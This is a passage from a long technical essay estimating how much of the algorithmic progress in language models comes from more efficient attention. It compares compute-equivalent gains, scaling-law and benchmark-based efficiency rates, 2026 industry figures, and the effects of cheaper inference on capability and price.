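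Counting steps also misses part of the benefit of sparse attention. The ratio equals a ratio of FLOPs only if every step uses the same number of FLOPs, which the team assumed. But sparse attention is designed to reduce the FLOPs per step, so the experiment measured its effect on learning and left out this saving. The saving was probably small here, because at GPT-2's usual length of 1,024 tokens, computing scores and blending values takes only about 8% of the training FLOPs of a 110-million-parameter model.

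### Where the sparse estimate comes from

The literature estimate for sparse attention has the opposite problem because it counts faster kernels as a compute-equivalent gain, which the team declined to do for FlashAttention.

The lower figure of 4.8 is based on results from Child, Gray and colleagues (2019), whose *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* is the source of the fixed patterns described earlier. They trained a 95-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text in sequences of 12,288 bytes. Compared with full attention, the sparse version cut the time per training step from 1.31 to 0.55, a factor of 2.4, and lowered the error from 1.00 to 0.99 bits per byte. It also matched Transformer-XL, which had more than twice as many parameters. Multiplying 2.4 by 2 for the difference in parameters gives 4.8. But the first factor measures time rather than compute, and the second compares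 two architectures that differ in much more than sparsity.

Child and colleagues' own full-attention run is the cleaner baseline. The dimensions they published imply that the sparse model needed about half as many FLOPs per step. Since it also reached a slightly lower error, its CEG was probably a little above 2 for sequences of this length. The gain also depends on whether the sparsity pattern suits the data. A version that reads tokens at regular intervals worked well on images, but its error on text was 1.13, worse than full attention.

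The upper figure of 7 is based on the 9-fold forward and 6-fold backward speedups of Yuan and colleagues' sparse kernels. If the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, the combined speedup is 6.75. These speedups are for attention alone and were measured against a Triton version of FlashAttention-2 on texts of 65,536 tokens. Yuan and colleagues did most of their training on texts of 8,192 tokens.

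The published dimensions of their model, which has 27 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token, allow a rough estimate for the whole training run:

| Sequence length | FLOPs per token, full attention | FLOPs per token, sparse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 11.0 billion | 8.1 billion | 1.4 |
| 65,536 | 46.3 billion | 10.4 billion | 4.5 |

The table counts only the forward pass, but including the backward pass would not change the ratios. The sparse model also reached a slightly lower loss, so its CEG at 8,192 tokens was probably somewhat above 1.4. That is far below 7, but it is still a respectable gain, similar to the one from layer normalisation in the larger nanoGPT model.

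The scores of FlashAttention and sparse attention would be much closer if both were measured the same way. If kernel speedups count, FlashAttention scores 2–4 and sparse attention up to 7. If only FLOPs count, FlashAttention scores 1 and sparse attention between 1 and 5, depending on text length.

The team said that all its compute-dependent innovations change attention. It suggested that the largest gains come from attention, but warned that the pattern might be a coincidence. The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the sparse estimate is too high for ordinary pretraining and partly because the list includes mixture of experts, which usually splits the feed-forward network and leaves attention unchanged.

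### Three denominators

The table below compares three changes to the 8-billion-parameter example by training FLOPs, GPU-hours and the resources needed to generate a token. Each entry is the old amount divided by the new one, so higher is better. The fused kernel replaces plain attention. Grouped-query attention replaces 32 KV heads with 8 and uses the saved parameters elsewhere. Sparse attention uses Yuan and colleagues' settings and replaces full attention in a model that already has a fused kernel and 8 KV heads.

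The estimates assume that all versions reach the same loss. For training, they assume that plain attention runs at 14% of an H100's peak, fused and sparse attention at 70%, and everything else at 50%. For decoding, they assume that a server with eight H100s handles as many users as its memory can hold, and that reading from memory is the only limit on speed.

| Change | Tokens | Training FLOPs | GPU-hours | Cost per output token |
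|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused kernel | 8,192 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.06 |
| Fused kernel | 131,072 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.06 |
| Grouped-query attention | 8,192 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Grouped-query attention | 131,072 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Sparse attention | 8,192 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 3.7 |
| Sparse attention | 131,072 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 10 |

The figure of 3.4 for the fused kernel is hypothetical. At 131,072 tokens, the attention scores for a single layer would take up 1.1 TB, so plain attention couldn't run and there is no measured baseline to divide by.

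The fused kernel does little for output tokens because each new token has only one query per head, and its scores need far less memory than the keys and values. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) nevertheless reports that FlashAttention's speedups are especially large when decoding long texts. Since the kernel reduces memory traffic by only about 6%, a larger gain would have to come from something else, such as dividing the work better across the chip. The kernel helps more with the user's prompt, where the gain is about the same as in training.

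The gains in the last column also depend on how many people share the server. With a single user, reading the weights makes up much more of the memory traffic. Grouped-query attention then gives a gain of only 1.2 times at 8,192 tokens and 2.6 times at 131,072, while sparse attention gives 1.05 and 1.9 times at the same lengths. Yuan and colleagues cite estimates that attention takes 70 to 80% of decoding time at 64,000 tokens. Their method reads 11.6 times less data at about that length, which would make decoding 2.8 to 3.7 times as fast overall.

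A forecast that starts from growth in training FLOPs should measure efficiency gains per training FLOP, because that growth already includes the effect of faster kernels. The same measure suits a legal threshold set in FLOPs. Switching to FlashAttention doesn't give a developer a more capable model for 10²⁵ FLOPs, but training on long texts with sparse attention may.

The Chicago team asked what a developer can train on a given number of chips, and GPU-hours show this. For the 110-million-parameter model, FlashAttention saved as much time as adding 51% more GPUs would have, if the work divided perfectly among them. Layer normalisation had a CEG of 1.42 and rotary embeddings 1.35. If neither changed the time per step, FlashAttention was the most valuable of the three to a developer who couldn't buy more chips, even though its CEG was exactly 1.

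Cost per output token determines how many users a given stock of chips can support, or how many copies of a model it can run in parallel. Grouped-query attention scores about 1 on both training measures, but it lets the same chips generate four times as many tokens on a busy server.

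## How fast algorithms improve, and how much of it is attention

A compute-equivalent gain describes one innovation, or a few tested together. Forecasters often need a rate for the whole field, meaning how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. Most estimates of this rate come from records of existing models. These records reflect the effects of unpublished innovations, but estimates based on them can't show how much of the gain came from attention. Experiments can measure the effect of each innovation separately, though the published experiments use small models.

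### A scaling law with a time term

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results from hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, and added the date as a third influence. In simplified form:

loss = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

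N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. E is the loss that no model can get below. The constants a and b set how quickly each parameter and each token becomes more useful. Since training compute is about 6ND, the compute needed for a given loss shrinks by a factor of e^(a + b) every year.

The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8 months, so it falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, each year. A loss that once took 10²³ FLOPs to reach would take about an eighth of that two years later.

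The date accounts for any improvement that parameters and tokens don't explain, whether from a better architecture, better data or better training settings. The equation has no separate term for any particular innovation. Anson Ho, who led the study, later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the total gain was fairly stable, but that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of it from data to parameters.

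### The fall in compute at a fixed capability

Researchers can also pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it and see how their training compute fell over time:

yearly rate = (earlier compute / later compute)^(1 / years between them)

If one model reaches a benchmark score with 10²⁵ FLOPs and another matches it 18 months later with 10²⁴, algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of 10^(1/1.5), or 4.6, a year.

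This method requires fewer assumptions than a scaling law, but few models perform at any one level, so a single pair can distort the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, a fivefold monthly gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Comparisons over longer periods are more believable. The small OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Ho uses the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores to derive a rate of 2- to 5-fold a year.

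Ho and colleagues used both methods in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. Their main estimate was that algorithms improve 6-fold a year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher compared models at fixed levels of capability and got a higher figure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a statistical model to estimate 3-fold a year. The table gives the figures from Ho's review.

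| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| The same paper, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| The same paper, simple regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | |
| Scher, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
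| Ho's overall guess in the review | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The two overall guesses have 80% intervals, and most other ranges are 95% intervals. Ho's guess covers all training, including post-training, when developers turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant.

An improvement of 3-fold a year compounds to about 700-fold over six years, 6-fold a year to 47,000-fold, and 10-fold a year to a million-fold. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Ho doubts that differences in architecture and training algorithms could explain a factor of a million between them.

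### What stands for compute

Whether these rates include gains in attention depends on how the researchers measured compute. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study calculated it from parameters and tokens. Switching to FlashAttention doesn't change the number of parameters, the number of tokens or the loss, so it had no effect on the estimate. Sparse attention is nearly as hard to detect, because the formula for compute, 6ND (six times parameters times tokens), leaves out the arithmetic that sparse attention saves.

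The later studies used estimates of training compute. Analysts usually calculate these as 6ND when they know a model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D). Otherwise, they multiply GPU-hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation. The table shows how a change to attention in pretraining affects each measure.

| Change | Parameters × tokens | Count of all training FLOPs | GPU-hours × assumed utilisation |
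|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel | No effect | No effect | Lower |
| Smaller KV cache | No effect | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Sparse attention | No effect | Lower | Lower |

Estimates based on GPU-hours can therefore count some of the benefit of faster kernels as algorithmic progress. Suppose analysts assume 40% utilisation throughout, while the true figure rises from 30% to 50% over four years. They overestimate the compute used by the early models and underestimate the compute used by the late ones. The ratio of actual to estimated compute rises by a factor of 50/30, or 1.67, which looks like algorithmic progress of 1.14-fold a year. On a log scale, that is about 7% of a 6-fold yearly gain.

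The real leak is probably smaller, because published utilisation figures show no clear upward trend.

### Differences between companies

The 2024 scaling law assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out in 2025 that this assumption can bias the result, because a developer's methods may be related to how much compute it uses.

Suppose, for example, that each year every company's efficiency triples and its training runs grow fourfold, but one company always uses ten times as much compute as another. The table shows the rate a statistical model would estimate if it ignored differences in efficiency.

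| Efficiency of the larger company relative to the smaller | True yearly progress | Estimated yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| The same | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Half as high | 3-fold | 8.7-fold |

If the larger company also has better methods, the statistical model attributes its whole lead to compute. The model then overestimates the effect of the fourfold growth in training runs and underestimates algorithmic progress. If the larger company is wasteful, compute seems less useful than it is, and algorithmic progress seems faster.

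Ho accepts the criticism and writes that growth rates might be as much as 9 times slower than his paper estimated, which would reduce a 3-fold yearly gain to about 1.13-fold. Gundlach and colleagues describe a possible correction of roughly a factor of ten to the total gain since 2012, which would still leave a doubling every year. Both corrections might apply under certain conditions, and nobody has good enough data on companies' methods to know which is closer to the truth.

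A commenter on Scher's post raised a related problem. Scher's sample includes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, and many observers believe their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Suppose two models reach the same capability in one year, an efficient one with 10²⁵ FLOPs and a wasteful one with 4 × 10²⁵. A year later, a third model matches them with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The drop in compute is 4-fold if measured from the efficient model and 16-fold if measured from the wasteful one.

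The commenter accepted that later developers catch up with inefficient models cheaply, but suggested reporting one rate for catching up with Llama or Grok and another for GPT, Claude or Gemini. The first rate helps forecast how soon competitors will match a particular system. It is less useful for forecasting progress by the most advanced developers, who can improve only on the best existing methods.

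### What experiments can account for

Gundlach and colleagues say that Ho and colleagues' 2024 results imply a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They tried to reconstruct that total from individual innovations by removing modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

No single feature doubled efficiency. Moving normalisation from the end of each step to the start improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87. The AdamW optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each weight, improved it by a factor of 1.67 over an older method. The factor was 1.44 for rotary position embeddings and 1.17 for a newer activation function in the feed-forward network.

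The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their separate estimates to predict that reverting four features at once would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured reduction was only a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original Model T because the other parts don't suit it. The test would then exaggerate how much engines have improved. Multiplying published gains for individual innovations can therefore overstate their combined effect.

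Most of the historical gain came from changes that help more as compute increases. The table shows the contributions at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the typical compute of notable models in 2023.

| Source | Gain | Share of the gain on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
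| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Chinchilla rebalancing corrected a mistake in how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of 3.2, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

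The mistake wasted far more compute in large runs than in small ones. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting it saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and a factor of 18 at 10²⁴. The calculation assumes that developers followed the published advice, and it is unclear how many did.

The 3,360-fold total is 2.1-fold a year over eleven years. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with the 2.8-fold yearly rate from 2024, but that rate would give a total of about 93,000-fold over eleven years. A 22,000-fold total over the same period is 2.5-fold a year, so the two results are closer than that comparison suggests. The remaining 6.5-fold gap could come from better data, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens), many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

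### Progress without new ideas

A yearly rate of efficiency improvement is harder to interpret when the gains from an innovation depend on scale. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with it. Even if researchers had invented nothing after the transformer, efficiency measured against LSTMs would still have risen every year.

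Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all with the same design. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Relative to ordinary transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct, but a company that already uses transformers can't gain again from switching to them.

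The scale at which gains are measured matters even over one year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOPs, so the gain seems to be 3.3-fold. But when the company tests its 2026 methods at the old scale of 10²⁵ FLOPs, matching the result with the 2025 methods takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, a gain of only 2.5-fold.

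The larger figure measures what the company achieved while its training runs were growing, so the smaller one is a better guide to what the same research would achieve with a fixed supply of compute. Davidson expects the difference to be modest for companies that measure progress every few months, because compute has little time to grow between measurements. The difference is much larger in a study that compares today's models with LSTMs from 2012.

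If much of the historical gain depended on scale, limits on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Developers with small budgets would have gained much less than the average rate suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOPs was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

### The reach of small experiments

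The evidence for this scale dependence comes from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with at most 20.5 million. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the measured curve by five orders of magnitude.

Over that distance, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the gain. If the difference between the two slopes is 25% larger or smaller and the curves still match the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. A less careful method, which doesn't keep the curves matched to those measurements, gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is more certain than the figure of 3,360.

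The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. With better settings at each size, LSTMs might have improved faster with compute, which would shrink the transformer's extrapolated lead.

The experiments could hardly have detected reductions in attention's arithmetic, because the models processed only 128 tokens at a time. The published dimensions imply that scoring and blending take at most about 4% of the arithmetic in the largest transformer, so eliminating that work would have improved measured efficiency by a factor of no more than 1.04. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out innovations such as FlashAttention.

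### Better data and better models

An experiment published in September 2026 measured the effect of training data separately, which neither the 2024 scaling law nor Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had done. The researchers took one openly published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of recipes and datasets across years. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from web pages linked from Reddit, like those used to train GPT-2, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb.

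They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the gains from 2019 to 2025 were:

| Change | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

If the separate gains multiplied, the combined gain would be 44-fold, about three times what the researchers measured. They concluded that data and model improvements hardly interact, because adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add up in benchmark scores need not multiply in compute. As in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the gains from separate changes overstate the combined gain.

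Data may not account for such a large share of the improvement in frontier models. Small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare for useless material, and a developer that filters a large collection too strictly soon runs out of text. The share also depends on the benchmarks, which were multiple-choice questions in English. Such questions suit filtered educational web pages better than, say, a dataset with a lot of program code and legal opinions.

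Grouped-query attention is part of the Llama 3 recipe, but its benefit doesn't appear in these results because the researchers counted only training compute, calculated as 6ND. They describe FlashAttention and sparse attention as innovations that made larger amounts of compute usable. Without them, a developer with a bigger cluster might run out of memory or find training impractically slow. An experiment that gives every recipe the same small amount of compute can't measure that benefit.

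Ho also thinks that better data explains much of the measured progress. One reason is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. That is roughly a 33-fold reduction in training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Developers who can learn from an existing model do save this compute, but the saving doesn't show how to build a model more capable than any that exists.

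### Adopting attention and making it cheaper

Attention contributed to algorithmic progress first when developers replaced recurrent networks with transformers, and then as they spent years making the transformer's attention more efficient.

The first change was very valuable by every estimate. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study put it at a factor of 60, and the University of Chicago team at 20 to 50. Gundlach and colleagues found a factor of 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels. These factors are upper limits for attention alone, because the transformer has other new features. But they leave out the benefit of processing all tokens in parallel, which raises utilisation without changing the FLOP count.

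The published rates include almost nothing from the second change, but the earlier 8-billion-parameter example gives a rough limit on its size. At 8,192 tokens, a fused kernel reduced GPU-hours by a factor of 1.35, and sparse attention reduced them by a further factor of 1.05. The combined factor of 1.4 works out to about 1.09-fold a year over the four years since FlashAttention appeared. If forecasters measured progress in GPU-hours, more efficient attention would account for about 8% of a 3-fold yearly gain on a log scale, and about 5% of a 6-fold gain.

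The share would be larger for training on long texts. At 131,072 tokens, the same estimates give a hypothetical combined factor of 7.5, but developers do most of their pretraining on much shorter sequences. Nearly all of the measured progress since 2017 must therefore have come from data, better use of compute and the growing advantage of transformers at larger scales.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

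AI companies have much better data on their own training runs than outside researchers do, but they rarely publish any. Anthropic released some in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train.

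*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic said "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish also said that outsiders have generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses. If so, studies based on public estimates have understated Anthropic's efficiency. They have also understated the rate of progress only if the error grew over time. If analysts were right about the models of 2024 but assumed three times the actual compute for those of 2026, the true annual rate would be 1.7 times the measured one. If their estimates were three times too high in both years, the measured rate would be correct.

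McCandlish added that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. Whitfill warned about this kind of difference between companies.

Anthropic's statement covers a broader kind of progress than most of the published estimates. IT之家 lists figures Kaplan gave for several OpenAI models. The loss comes from pretraining, and the capability score comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

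| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, it rose from 130 to 140 with almost the same loss. These improvements came from post-training, mostly reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments both measure progress by pretraining loss, which would miss nearly all of these improvements. Not all of the improvement is algorithmic, though, since reinforcement learning also uses compute.

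Progress in pretraining also seems to have sped up. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The losses don't show how much of the change came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, but they are a reason to doubt that a rate estimated from models up to 2023, or even 2025, still holds.

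Scale dependence alone can't easily explain Anthropic's figures. If most progress came from using old innovations in ever larger training runs, models trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOPs shouldn't have been able to advance the frontier in 2026. Ho had already noticed that capabilities improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely explanation. Gundlach and colleagues' study ends in 2023, so the sources of progress may have changed since then.

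Faster attention kernels can't explain the low compute totals either, because they leave the FLOP count unchanged. They may have contributed indirectly by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Sparse attention reduces FLOPs, but mainly on long texts. It could account for a large part of the progress in Claude models only if it mattered far more in reinforcement learning, where models write long answers, than in ordinary pretraining.

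## Cheaper inference, longer contexts and capability

A model can do better without extra pretraining if it reasons for longer, tries a problem several times or works through more steps. All of these require more output tokens, and the compute needed to generate them depends heavily on attention. More efficient attention can therefore make models more capable in ways that estimates based on pretraining loss would miss. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the quadratic complexity of plain attention as a basic limit on test-time scaling, which means improving answers by using more compute on each one.

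### From cache size to sessions per GPU

The size of the KV cache limits how many long sessions a GPU can handle at once. Suppose a company spreads a model's weights over many H100s and has 40 GB left on each for caches. If every session contains 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 English words, DeepSeek-V3's cache takes up 100,000 × 70,272 bytes = 7.0 GB per session, so five sessions fit on each GPU. The table repeats the calculation for other models, using the bytes per token given earlier.

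| Model | Bytes per token | Cache per session | Sessions in 40 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit cache | 131,072 | 13.1 GB | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit cache | 36,864 | 3.7 GB | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V1 67B | 389,120 | 38.9 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 | 7.0 GB | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 | 0.36 GB | 111 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.09 GB | 449 |

The V1 row is hypothetical, since that model accepted only 4,096 tokens. The last two rows leave out the sliding-window entries, which take up little memory at this length.

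At $3 per GPU-hour, the price in Karpathy's nanochat calculation, keeping one session in memory for an hour costs 60 cents with V3 and less than 1 cent with V4.1-Flash. The saving on a whole answer is smaller because the company still pays for arithmetic. Generating 50 tokens per second for each of the 449 sessions with V4.1-Flash's 16 billion active parameters would take about 720 trillion FLOP/s, or 73% of an H100's 16-bit peak. Shrinking the cache further would then help little, because the chip would have almost no computing power left for more users.

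### Longer answers, more attempts and longer tasks

With full attention, a model rereads all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, so a long chain of reasoning requires disproportionately more memory traffic than a short one. Llama 3.1 8B reads about 66 GB from its cache over a 1,000-token answer, not counting the prompt. It reads 26 TB over a 20,000-token answer, or 400 times as much, which takes an H100 about 8 seconds instead of 0.02. If the model read at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, the long answer would need only about a fifth of that traffic, plus the work of selecting those tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises the arithmetic per output token by only a quarter.

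Several attempts at the same problem can share the cache for the prompt, but each needs its own cache for its output. With a 10,000-token prompt and 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the caches take up 71 GB in DeepSeek-V3 and 0.9 GB in V4.1-Flash.

Agents, models that use tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out tasks, increase the demand for storage. Each tool call returns text that the model has to process, and the system must either keep the cache until the next step or compute it again. DeepSeek lists storing and moving caches among the main obstacles to running agents on longer tasks.

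Reinforcement learning also needs long outputs during training, since the model has to make many attempts, called rollouts, at each task. Epoch AI argues in its essay on long-context inference that longer tasks require more rollouts, not just longer ones, because the model succeeds less often and would otherwise have little to learn from. Checking a long output can also take a long chain of reasoning.

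At 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes. If memory is the only limit, a GPU with room for five sessions completes 216 rollouts a day, and one with room for 111 completes about 4,800, but each rollout still takes 33 minutes. The essay quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who points out that experiments become much harder to repeat quickly when a model needs three hours to respond.

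### The value of reasoning training

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates the compute-equivalent gain from teaching a model to reason at length. It compares GPT-4o with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it, using a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models.

On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the gain was about 9-fold. Ho and Berg's estimates for other reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of around 10-fold. They think the reasoning models took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they were built on.

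Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which made it possible to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. Each contributed about half of the gain on a log scale, so a tenfold gain would be roughly a 3.2-fold gain from training multiplied by a 3.2-fold gain from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20.

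About half of the gain therefore depends directly on having enough compute to generate long answers. The other half also depends on this to some extent, because reinforcement learning requires long rollouts for the model to learn from. But efficient attention would not have produced the gain without reasoning training, and the first reasoning models didn't need the newest attention methods. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, which compressed the cache but still read every entry, and released R1 months before introducing sparse attention.

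The estimate is also very uncertain. Ho and Berg had few models to work with, and they had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet amounted to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in areas such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

Later progress suggests that reasoning remained important. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning.

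### Falling prices at a fixed score

If more efficient attention and other methods make inference cheaper, the price of a given level of performance should fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's measurements of the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks. This cost fell by 47% per quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year (0.53⁴), a fall of about 13-fold.

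In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold reduction. The cost of achieving a given score usually falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. The decline starts at a rate of 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted:

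log(cost) = a + b × score + c × time

The score is on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c gives the change in price over time at a fixed score. The study also analyzes open-weight models separately to reduce the influence of profit margins, since any company can download and serve them. It then divides the result by the fall in hardware prices.

| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | AIME mathematics |
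|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 90% interval for the adjusted figure | 1.5 to 6.8 | 1.4 to 7.9 |

They call the remaining threefold fall algorithmic progress. It includes every technical improvement outside the hardware, such as better training data, mixture of experts and learning from larger models.

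The result depends on which models Gundlach and colleagues include. The table covers only those that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. When they included all open-weight models, the adjusted figure for GPQA fell to 0.85, which would mean that costs rose slightly. They suggest that developers of the other models had different aims, such as speed.

The hardware adjustment is also debatable. *The Price of Progress* treats a 30% yearly improvement as a 30% fall in cost, so it divides by 1.43. But Epoch AI's underlying estimate is that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give an algorithmic factor of about 3.5.

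The two studies' estimates differ less than some earlier ones did. Epoch AI had previously found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, but it measured the price per token. Newer models often write many more tokens to answer the same question, so the price per token can fall much faster than the cost of an answer.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even as inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the best result costs 10 times as much as before.

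### Attention's share of the price decline

None of these studies isolates attention, and other explanations could account for most of the fall in price.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main reason for the threefold yearly gain. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones distilled from them, until a small model reaches a score that used to require a large one. The small model costs less to run than the large one, even if its attention is no more efficient.

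Byrnes also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the similarity between this rate and estimates of training efficiency, because he thinks the two have different causes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead treats the two kinds of measurement as agreeing and combines them into one estimate.

Better chips also lower prices, perhaps by more than the usual adjustment accounts for. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, each unit of computing capacity became about 1.8 times as useful for agents. If the price per unit didn't also rise, a study that adjusts only for the price of FLOPs would mistakenly attribute this gain to algorithms.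 The capacity figures are more recent than the data in *The Price of Progress*, so they don't show how large the error was in that study.

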